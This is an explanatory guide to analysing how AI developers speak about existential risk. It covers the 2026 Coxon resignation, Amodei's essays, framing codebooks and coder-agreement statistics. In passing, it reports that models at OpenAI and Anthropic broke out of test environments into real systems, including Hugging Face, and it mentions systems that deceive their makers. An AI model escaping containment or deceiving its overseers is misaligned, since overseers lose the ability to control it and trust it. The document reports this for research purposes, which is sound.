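# Analysing How AI Developers Write and Speak About Existential Risk

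## What AI developers say about catastrophe and why it is disputed

AI developers, meaning the companies that build leading AI models and the executives who speak for them, say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, is usually called existential risk. Companies rarely say that their own products might kill everyone, and people disagree sharply about why AI developers do. Linguists and communication researchers study this question by analysing discourse, which is language in use, treated as a social practice that both reflects and shapes institutions and power. They look at which words the warnings contain, whom the speakers present as the danger or the rescuer, and which responses the wording makes seem reasonable.

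### The September 2026 episode

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, for the Associated Press, that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human intelligence, and a self-improving system would build its own successors.

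Coxon also wrote, "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and gave the end of the decade as the date. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) has the fuller text, in which he denied that this was a "marketing stunt" and said that executives and senior researchers tone down what they say to the press while admitting fear in private. By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

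Two current Anthropic employees backed him almost at once. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", personally estimated the chance at above 10 per cent within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He rated the risk from existing models as "low", according to the Bahraini news site GDN Online. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI models, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity.

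So none of the three was speaking for the company. Coxon had just left it, Marks disclaimed it, and Hubinger moved within two sentences from "we" to "I personally think", which leaves it unclear whom the "we" covers. Much of the argument that followed ignored this. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), commentators widely took Hubinger's post for either a communications gaffe or "a calculated dose of fear marketing from Anthropic". The timing invited the suspicion of marketing, because Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Nolan reported that the listing might come by mid-October and value the company at close to $2 trillion, and that OpenAI also planned a share sale.

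Journalists compared Hubinger's number with earlier estimates, including Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%" and the 25 per cent given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Nolan also cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave 5 per cent to extinction or a similarly severe outcome. These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years. Hinton's range, as Axios reported it, is for extinction with no date. Amodei's 25 per cent is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, gave no number in his post. He wrote that if people build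 superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

### The main texts, 2023 to late 2026

The public record of such warnings goes back well before September 2026, and the earliest widely discussed texts did not come from developers.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for an immediate moratorium on developing more powerful systems (Serazio, 2026, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*). They included Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Steve Wozniak of Apple, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

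In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement did not ask anyone to stop anything, which may be part of why they could sign. It was a campaign group's text that developers joined, though it is often treated as a statement by the AI industry.

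After that, executives increasingly wrote for themselves, Amodei most of all. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) described the benefits he hoped for. In the summer of 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer", and that it was an "outrageous lie" that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely. In late January 2026 he published a darker companion to the 2024 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" and, a few lines later, that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. By June Amodei had turned to government.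 In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likened political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

The requests grew more drastic over the summer of 2026. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, sets out the order of events. In early June Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work. In late July Altman said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. Around the same time, more than 1,300 employees of several AI companies, by Nolan's count, asked the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed that petition too, though it is best to treat it as a text by employees. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments and into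 real computer systems. In OpenAI's case the target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself, and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (quoted from the New York Times in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. The blogger Brittney Ball called the essay "a real reversal" in *Dario Amodei Wants Two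 More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). In the essay, Amodei dismissed the 2023 pause letter as premature, arguing that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. He said he had changed his mind because AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and because of the attack on Hugging Face.

A sequel followed on 30 November, this time accompanied by a decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related projects. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

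One company's chief executive, Amodei, dominates this list, partly because he writes long essays and journalists cover them. Anyone who studies only the most discussed texts will therefore learn more about him than about developers in general.

### Three readings of the warnings

Those who think the alarm is sincere say that the speakers work closest to the systems and are frightened by what they see. They say developers keep building because a company that stopped alone would lose the lead to whichever competitor worries least. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap, not hypocrisy. Marks gave much the same account from the inside, citing commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, goes further and treats the speakers' sincerity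 as settled. He argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that the warnings would be an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot.

Others see the warnings as commercial or political strategy, and they explain this in three ways. The warnings may advertise the product, since a model that could end civilisation must surely be good enough for office work. They may draw attention away from copyright, bias and pollution. Or they may prepare the ground for rules that only large, well-connected companies can meet. Alexander rejects all three explanations and considers the last the most popular. The sales-pitch hypothesis is the claim that developers warn of catastrophe mainly because warnings make their products seem powerful or win them favourable rules. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026) makes close to the pure form of this claim in *Big AI Wants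 You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, arguing that tales of rogue AI bring press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat comes from the companies themselves. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) prefers the word criti-hype, which means criticism or warning that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. Jones still thinks that AI-built bioweapons are a serious danger, so a person can call the warnings hype without thinking AI is safe. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) offers a different commercial explanation for the calls to slow down, which is that a race that costs billions may not be the best thing to sell to investors.

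Others think both are true, but in different ways. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, says that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that it helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to. Dave Karpf (2026) considers Amodei's motives in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but says that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering and every one of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that technology companies cultivated a myth about their own genius for so long that they now seem to believe it.

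### What the study of wording can add

Karpf remarks that nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally. Readers will find responsible leadership in it if they think he is the good AI executive, and more salesmanship if they think he is a huckster. If Karpf is right, rereading the essay will do little to settle the dispute, and it may help to ask narrower questions that both groups could answer the same way.

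Some disputes concern framing, which is the selection of what to stress in defining a problem, explaining its causes, judging it and proposing a remedy. In Amodei's essay, the problem is that capabilities are outrunning safety work. The causes are a commercial race and the prospect that authoritarian powers will lead if others hold back. Amodei calls building too fast "reckless" but says that not building at all would deprive humanity of benefits. His remedy is a slowdown that companies agree on and outsiders verify. Karpf accepts much of this, including the commercial race, but disagrees about the remedy. He argues that evaluators without government backing will be captured by the companies they watch, and he wants state enforcement instead. People could disagree about this even if they agreed on the probability of extinction. Philip Ball likewise argues that the real counter-argument to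 the warnings concerns their framing rather than their numbers.

Critical discourse analysis (CDA) is a family of methods that links the wording of texts to power relations and social effects. An analyst using CDA would ask who gets to speak as an authority on extinction, and how. For example, Stanciuc describes Hubinger as a "serving executive", while Philip Ball writes that he and Coxon "might be mere foot soldiers". Hubinger's job was the same in both press articles, but the first description gives his 10 per cent figure the company's authority and the second removes most of it. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

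Another method is to count phrases. A writer at Quartz found that Amodei used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times in his January essay, and judged that the essay "also reads as a positioning statement". The count is easy to check, but the judgement does not follow from it without an argument about what the metaphor does. One could argue that, because countries have rivals and armies, the phrase presents a commercial product as a matter of national security. However, someone sincerely worried about national security might choose the same words.

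An analyst who decides beforehand which statements to examine and what to look for in them can establish what Hubinger and the others asserted, how firmly, on whose behalf and what remedy they proposed. Judging whether Hubinger's 10 per cent is a good estimate requires facts about AI systems and the people who control them, which a study of wording cannot supply.

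## Choosing the statements and coding what they say

One suspicion is that Anthropic frightens people in order to sell Claude. No text can confirm this directly, because it is about a motive. But if fear is meant to sell, there should be more of it in texts for customers and investors. An analyst can therefore ask whether, in the year before its share sale, Anthropic warned of catastrophe more often or more firmly in those texts than in texts for legislators. People who think the warnings are sincere can also accept this question and say beforehand what answer they expect. Unlike "is this essay manipulative?", it has a possible answer that would count against the view of whoever asked it.

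### Choosing the texts

A study's corpus is the set of texts it analyses. To define one, an analyst has to decide whose statements to include, from what kinds of text, for which audiences and between which dates.

It matters who made a statement, as the confusion over Evan Hubinger's post showed. A company's blog, its chief executive's essays, a researcher's post and a campaign group's statement that executives signed are different kinds of evidence about what "developers" say. A study can include all four if it labels them separately.

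Genre can also mislead by limiting which risks a company mentions. Companies with publicly traded shares in the US must file an annual report called a 10-K, with a section on their most significant risks. False or incomplete filings can lead to enforcement, lawsuits or even criminal charges, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*. But the law asks only for what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a 10-K includes harm to everybody else only if it threatens the company's finances. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the type of risk in 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic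 processes. Anthropic will have to file 10-Ks now that its shares trade publicly, and someone will surely compare them with Dario Amodei's essays. If the essays give extinction more attention, much of the difference will come from the genre.

A statement's audience is harder to identify, since anyone can read a blog post. It is safest to use texts with a known audience, such as testimony to a legislature or a presentation to investors.

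Researchers should choose the period before reading the texts. A corpus limited to September 2026 would make developers look obsessed with extinction. Comparing equal periods before and after an event is better, but events overlap. Anthropic filed for a share sale in June 2026, and news that models had broken out of their test environments came the same summer. More warnings after June would be equally consistent with a sales campaign and with alarm at the break-outs.

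### The trouble with searching for "extinction"

A corpus gathered by searching for words about existential risk can't show how often a developer uses them. Suppose a developer publishes 1,000 pages in a year and 20 of them mention extinction. A search for "extinction" returns only those 20, so every page in the corpus mentions it, although the true share is 2 per cent. The analyst can't calculate that share from the 20 pages alone. Searching for "risk" has the same defect and also returns pages about unrelated subjects, such as credit risk.

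Analysts can avoid this problem by collecting texts under a rule that ignores what they say about risk, such as taking every post on the company's site between two dates, or a random sample of them. They then search that corpus and report hits as a share of the whole. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Unmitigated?*, a study of 200 of the world's largest companies. They used keyword searches to find policies and web pages, but they also took an annual report from every company, whatever was in it. They could therefore count companies that acknowledged no AI risk, which a corpus made only of pages that mention AI risk would have missed. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none, and for the largest 1,000 the estimate was 62 per cent.

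When keywords are unavoidable, they need testing. Saeri and colleagues first gathered documents they knew were relevant, from ten companies chosen to be dissimilar. They then scored each candidate set of keywords on sensitivity (the share of the known documents it found) and precision (the share of its results that were relevant). They prioritised sensitivity and kept the first 80 Google results for each company. The search still supplied only 48 per cent of the final 539 documents. A separate collection of annual reports supplied 37 per cent, and AI agents sent to look for missed documents found the rest.

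Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested only the precision of their keywords. They checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI, but they acknowledge that this does not show what the keywords missed. For existential risk, the misses could be serious. A search for "extinction" or "catastrophe" would not catch Amodei's phrase "really, really badly", for example.

### Compared with whom?

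Researchers need a comparison group to show that developers talk in an unusual way, however well they gather the developers' own texts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read AI risk statements from three groups: the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies drawn at random, and 20 that had just begun to list AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Vague boilerplate appeared in all three groups, so it was not peculiar to the technology companies. But those companies stood out for tending to blame risks to society on misuse by third parties.

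The right comparison depends on which explanation is being tested. For the claim that commercial interest produces the warnings, the natural comparison is with academic researchers who share the worry but have no model to sell, and with executives who have one but play down the risk. Scott Alexander's claim that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies can be checked against their earlier writings. To find out whether the language is peculiar to AI, one might collect what firms in other hazardous industries say about their own products.

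A well-designed study can still leave out the most interesting speakers. Saeri and colleagues found that 15 per cent of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals in conflict with human ones, while 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination. These figures are surprising given the impression that the industry talks mostly about existential risk. But the study ranked companies by stock market value in December 2025, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed, so it left out the two companies at the centre of the dispute.

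### What a frame does

Once the texts are chosen, the analyst needs a consistent way to describe what each passage does, and frame analysis offers one. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) describes four functions of a frame, which are to define a problem, identify its causes, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. He adds that framing makes the selected aspects more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). His example is the cold war frame in American news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral judgement, and US support for the other side was the remedy.

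He illustrates the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers said that one programme was certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they said that 400 people would die under that programme, 22 per cent preferred it. Hubinger could similarly have reversed his estimate and written that there was a somewhat under 90 per cent chance that AI would not kill everyone within the decade.

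Three of Entman's remarks matter for coding, the work of attaching labels to passages. A sentence may perform several of the four functions or none, so a coder must be able to apply several labels or none. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, American news coverage presented two remedies, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war, and hardly discussed negotiation. Coders need a list of possible remedies to notice which are missing, so a study of developers' remedies should list the options in advance, including stopping altogether. Entman also criticises coders who simply add up positive and negative statements as if each counted the same. Such a tally counts a warning in a title the same as one forty paragraphs down, so it is worth recording where each occurs.

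Sociologists who study protest use a related scheme. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) distinguishes diagnostic framing, which identifies a problem and who is to blame for it; prognostic framing, which proposes a solution and a plan for reaching it; and motivational framing, which gives people a reason to join in. The first two largely overlap with Entman's four functions. Motivational framing is a useful addition because an audience can accept the problem and the remedy but still not take part.

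Benford had studied this in the US nuclear disarmament movement, where he identified four "vocabularies of motive", or kinds of reason that activists gave for acting: severity (how bad the threat is), urgency (how soon people must respond), efficacy (the claim that action can work) and propriety (the claim that people have a duty to act). Activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and they made up for this by talking more about duty. Hubinger's post has some of the same imbalance. His estimate conveys severity and its ten-year horizon conveys urgency, but his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence counts against efficacy.

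Benford also found peace groups bitterly divided over the cause of the threat, with explanations that included runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism and the two superpowers. Benford and Snow report that the diagnosis of a problem tends to narrow the solutions that seem reasonable. Similarly, in the dispute over AI, a speaker who blames a race between companies will tend to propose that they slow down together, while one who blames the companies themselves will want somebody else in charge.

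Coders need to take care when applying the scheme to corporations instead of protesters. Disarmament activists wanted ordinary people to put pressure on those who controlled the weapons, whereas AI developers control the technology they warn about. When an executive says "we must act", the action could be new legislation or building the next model before a competitor does. A coder therefore has to record who is supposed to act as well as what they should do.

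### A small codebook

A codebook defines each label, or code, and says when to apply it. Benford (1997) thought the time was "ripe for systematic empirical studies" of framing by movements, and such studies seem hard to carry out without a codebook. The one below combines Entman's functions with the vocabularies of motive. Its examples from company documents are taken from quotations in *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), and those for severity and urgency come from the 2023 extinction statement and Amodei's January 2026 essay.

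| Code | Apply it when the speaker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | names a harm | Anthropic warns of "large-scale devastation through deliberate misuse". |
| Cause | says who or what produces the harm | Google writes of AI that "its evolving capabilities and uses create potential for misapplication". The cause is the technology, and no company appears. |
| Judgement | calls an actor or action right or wrong | Google says that leaving some contentious uses of AI to companies alone "would be undemocratic". |
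| Remedy | says what someone should do | Anthropic: "Whatever regulations we arrive at should be as surgical as possible". |
| Severity | stresses the scale of the harm | The heads of three developers signed a statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. |
| Urgency | stresses that the danger is near or time is short | Amodei: "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023. |
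| Efficacy | says whether an action can work | OpenAI: "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The sign is negative, and the actors are advocates. |
| Propriety | appeals to a duty | OpenAI: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". |

The coder takes one sentence at a time, reads the sentences around it, and applies as many codes as fit. A sentence that only names a harm, such as "AI could help someone make a bioweapon", gets the problem code but not the severity code. Adding "and kill millions" would earn it both. Each of the last four codes also takes a plus or a minus. Without the sign, an executive who dismisses extinction as fantasy would look the same in the data as one who fears it, and Hubinger's remark that the risk from existing models is "low" would count as a warning.

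Researchers disagree about how much of a codebook to write in advance. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote theirs before coding and published it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues drew their categories for business risks from a sample of the statements and took those for risks to society from an existing list. Fixing a codebook in advance makes it harder for researchers to adjust the definitions until they get the result they want, but the codebook will miss anything they didn't anticipate. Researchers usually compromise by trying a draft on texts outside the corpus, revising it, and then making no further changes.

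### What De, Lima and Zou found in 75 documents

De and colleagues carried out the closest existing study of developers' own documents. They used critical discourse analysis (CDA) to examine how chatbot companies construct the notion of safety in public. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the help of market-share data. They considered Microsoft but dropped it because its documents mostly addressed business customers.

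For each company, they used Google in a private browser window to search its web domain for pages containing any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They collected the top 25 results per company and finished by July 2025. The 75 documents are 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion or "perspective" pieces, and 9 help and research pages. They also excluded duplicates, broken pages, marketing and texts by outsiders, so it is a little surprising that they still had exactly 25 documents per company. Presumably they replaced the excluded pages with results from further down the list.

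The researchers coded the documents in three stages. In the structural stage, they labelled what the documents discussed, with codes such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". In the detailed stage, they coded language and strategy, with codes such as "Cautious Innovation" and "Metaphors". In the synoptic stage, they combined the two sets of codes, looked for omissions and alternative readings, and reconstructed the assumptions behind the texts.

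Their first finding concerns responsibility, which companies assign to themselves, governments, civil society and users. Google, for example, warns users not to trust a system more "than is warranted". De and colleagues contrast responsibility with accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harms that have happened. They find that the documents are vague about accountability. A company can promise great diligence without saying who will face consequences when something goes wrong.

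De and colleagues find that companies welcome government involvement in regulation while trying to limit it. Google urges caution over legal liability, since the wrong rules might "stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". Anthropic wants rules that are "surgical". De and colleagues use that word in their summary to describe what companies in general advocate, but it comes from a single Anthropic post, *The case for targeted regulation*. They cite the same post for Anthropic's call on governments to act promptly. Under the codebook above, the post would receive a plus for urgency as well as a remedy code for limited rules, and quoting only "surgical" would leave out the urgency.

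The third finding is that the companies present themselves as the proper authorities on AI safety. OpenAI writes that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and lists the experts and former security officials who advise its safety committee. Anthropic points to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Google argues that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the "vast majority" of cases, but concedes that companies alone should not set standards for the most contentious uses. De and colleagues interpret this concession as strengthening Google's authority over everything else. They may be right, but the same analysis would presumably have found a claim to authority even if Google had conceded nothing, in which case the concession is not much evidence for their interpretation.

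The fourth theme is metaphors and analogies. Anthropic compares the testing of AI to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft. Google explains misspecified goals with a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet and a robot barista that throws the cup to deliver coffee faster. According to De and colleagues, such comparisons make AI seem momentous but manageable, as long as oversight continues. They link this to the companies' habit of describing safety as never finished. OpenAI, for example, writes that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". That may simply be true, but De and colleagues note that it also leaves room for failures.

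"Responsibility" and "accountability" were search terms, so the documents were almost certain to discuss responsibility. The findings on how companies divide responsibility, claim authority and use metaphors are more informative because the search terms did not determine them. Existential threats appear in the corpus, including bioweapons and systems that deceive their makers, but the study cannot measure how often companies raise them because the search terms did not include "extinction", "catastrophic" or even "risk". It also cannot test whether warnings help to sell products, because it excluded marketing pages. The search covered company domains, so it missed the essays Amodei publishes on his own website.

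The ranking also affected the sample, because Google's search engine, which belongs to one of the three companies studied, determined which 25 pages came first. Using a private window removes the influence of the user's search history but not that of the ranking itself. The search had no date limit, so the sample includes OpenAI's charter from 2018 and Google's long paper on AI governance from 2019, both published years before ChatGPT. The Google paper supplied the robots, the caution about liability and the argument for self-regulation, so a good part of what the study reports about Google in the age of chatbots comes from a text that predates them. Search ranking is a sensible way to choose texts for learning what a curious member of the public will come across, which was part of the study's purpose, but it is a poor guide to what companies say most often or say now. De and colleagues have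 published their documents and codebook, so anyone who doubts the result can code the texts again.

They do not report how well their coders agreed. Two of them independently coded five documents per company, refined the codebook and repeated the exercise. The first author then coded the whole corpus alone. They describe CDA as interpretive and their own readings as "situated", and agreement scores are not expected in that tradition. This is a fair defence for claims about what an analogy may suggest, but a weaker one for the claim that companies "frequently emphasized" something, because "frequently" implies a count, and the accuracy of a count depends on the coding.

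### Measuring whether coders agree

Suppose two coders each read the same 100 passages and mark them as urgent or not urgent. The numbers here are invented.

| | Coder B: urgent | Coder B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: urgent | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Coder A: not urgent | 7 | 70 | 77 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 passages, so raw agreement is 85 per cent. That sounds good, but most of it comes from passages that are plainly not urgent. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

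κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each assigned labels at random but at the same rate as before. Coder A says "urgent" 23 per cent of the time and coder B 22 per cent, so both would say it for 0.23 × 0.22, or about 5 per cent of passages. Both would say "not urgent" for 0.77 × 0.78, or about 60 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore about 65 per cent. The coders actually agreed on 85 per cent, which is 20 percentage points above chance out of a possible 35, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

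The weakness is easier to see in the 30 passages that at least one coder marked as urgent. Both coders marked only 15 of them. This disagreement doesn't show in their totals, because coder A would report that 23 per cent of passages convey urgency and coder B 22 per cent, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

The same raw agreement would have given a higher kappa if urgency had been more common. With 42 passages that both call urgent, 43 that neither does and the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement drops to 50 per cent and kappa rises to 0.70. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that their coders agreed on 95.5 per cent of sentences about reputational risk and 90 per cent of those about legal risk, yet kappa was lower for reputation (0.75) than for law (0.80). Reputational risk came up in only about two sentences per filing, compared with eleven for legal risk. Their figures imply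 that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 82 per cent on reputation and 50 per cent on law. Talk of extinction is probably rare in most company documents too, so a study that reports only raw agreement on it deserves some suspicion.

On the customary scale, 0.57 counts as "moderate". Human coders often do no better with material like this. Saeri and colleagues had people judge whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, which is, if anything, a clearer question than whether it conveys urgency, and kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. Agreement between their AI model and the human coders was higher, at 0.64 to 0.88. Allmendinger and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models as coders and checked them against a person. Kappa was 0.92 on a sample of incidents and 0.89 on passages from filings. Scores like these make it practical to code thousands of passages,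 but they do not show that the codes measure what the analyst intends, because a model and a person can both apply the same bad definition faithfully. A study of Anthropic's rhetoric that relied on Claude alone would also be open to the objection that Claude may be biased about the company that made it. Using a second model from another company and having people code a sample would partly answer that objection.

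When kappa is mediocre, the most useful next step is to read the passages the coders disagreed on. In the example, several of the 15 disagreements may involve passages that put the danger at "the end of the decade", which one coder considers soon and the other does not. The coders can then define in the codebook how many years count as urgent. They should test the new rule on passages they have not seen, because they would agree on the old ones anyway after discussing them.

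## How wording conveys catastrophe and urgency

Two coders can agree that a sentence sounds urgent without being able to say which words make it so. To identify those words, an analyst has to examine the sentence phrase by phrase. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay contains a good sentence to practise on: "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power."

The analyst first asks what happens in the sentence and who does it. Somebody is handing power to humanity, but Amodei doesn't say who. The analyst then looks at the words for time, scale and likelihood. "About to" puts the event close, "almost unimaginable" makes it huge, and no "may" or "could" makes it doubtful. To see what this wording contributes, the analyst writes another version that fits the same facts, such as "Anthropic and its competitors may soon build systems that give great power to whoever controls them". This version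 identifies the companies, makes the outcome less certain and gives the power to particular people.

The last step is to ask why someone with nothing to hide might have chosen the original wording. Amodei was asking whether humanity is mature enough for this power, so "humanity" was a natural subject. He has also openly named companies as a danger, writing in June 2026 that he worried AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Anyone who reads the missing agent in January as concealment has to explain why he was so open about it five months later.

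### An inventory of markers

A marker is a word or grammatical choice that an analyst counts as a sign of threat, urgency, scarcity or certainty. Each marker below occurs in developers' warnings but also has ordinary uses.

Modality is how a sentence expresses likelihood or obligation, with words such as "could", "will" and "must". OpenAI writes on its website that superintelligence "will be the most impactful technology humanity has ever invented" and "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". It also uses "could" for the benefits. OpenAI thus presents a large impact as certain but leaves open whether it will be good or bad, which may be what the company believed. A "could" in a securities filing is weaker evidence of a speaker's outlook than a "could" in an essay, because lawyers hedge almost everything. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies'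 annual reports typically describe AI risks in general or hypothetical terms. Meta, for example, warns investors that "there can be no assurance" that AI will benefit its business.

Time expressions and deadlines are the most obvious markers of urgency. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses is likely if the trends behind AI progress "continue for only a year or two longer". The word "only" makes an otherwise neutral period sound short. But a speaker who gives a date also risks being proved wrong, whereas "soon" is too vague to check. Forecasters are usually criticised for leaving dates out, so including one is not necessarily a sign of alarmism.

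Writers can omit the people responsible by using a passive verb, as in "to be handed", or by nominalisation, which turns an action into a noun. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of research on generative AI in universities, reports 800 passive constructions, 780 of them with no named agent, and 1,152 nominalisations of responsibilities. The researchers warn that their automatic rules don't measure grammar precisely. They consider the nouns more important than the passives, because a phrase such as "Governance is needed" suggests that responsibility exists without naming anyone who will convene, pay or enforce. Anthropic's post on regulation, which names governments in its first paragraph, contains a similar sentence: "Surgical, careful regulation will soon be needed." People who write about regulation need the noun, and one sentence without an agent doesn't show that the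 whole text lacks one.

A search for passives will also miss many sentences that leave out who acted. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) analyses two optimistic essays from 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett describes Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" as a passive construction that leaves out the bets and investments behind the result. He has a point about the effect, but the verb is active, so software that searched for passives would miss it.

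"We" can mean the company, the industry or everyone alive. In the June essay, Amodei wrote that "We could see clearly where the exponential was going", meaning people like himself who wanted to handle AI responsibly. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that "we" must get governments moving, and added "globally and collectively" to show that he now meant everybody. Altman gave no such signal when he wrote that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into chips that run AI. Barkett argues that such a "we" credits humanity with the work of particular firms and makes those firms seem indispensable to its future. English uses the same word for "we, including you" and "we, but not you", so a company that addresses the public at any length will slip between the two meanings. Replacing each "we" with a name helps show whether the sentence is still true, which matters most where the sentence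 gives somebody a duty.

Comparisons with nuclear war or pandemics convey severity briefly. Comparisons also suggest a response, since people associate nuclear weapons with treaties and state control, and aeroplanes with safety tests. In a June essay, Amodei proposed regulating AI like cars, aeroplanes or drugs for now, and wrote that the most powerful systems might later resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". A keyword count would include that nuclear comparison without showing that he applied it only to possible future systems. Elsewhere in the essay, however, he compared AI's effect on geopolitics to that of nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so". Someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe on this scale has few other comparisons to choose from.

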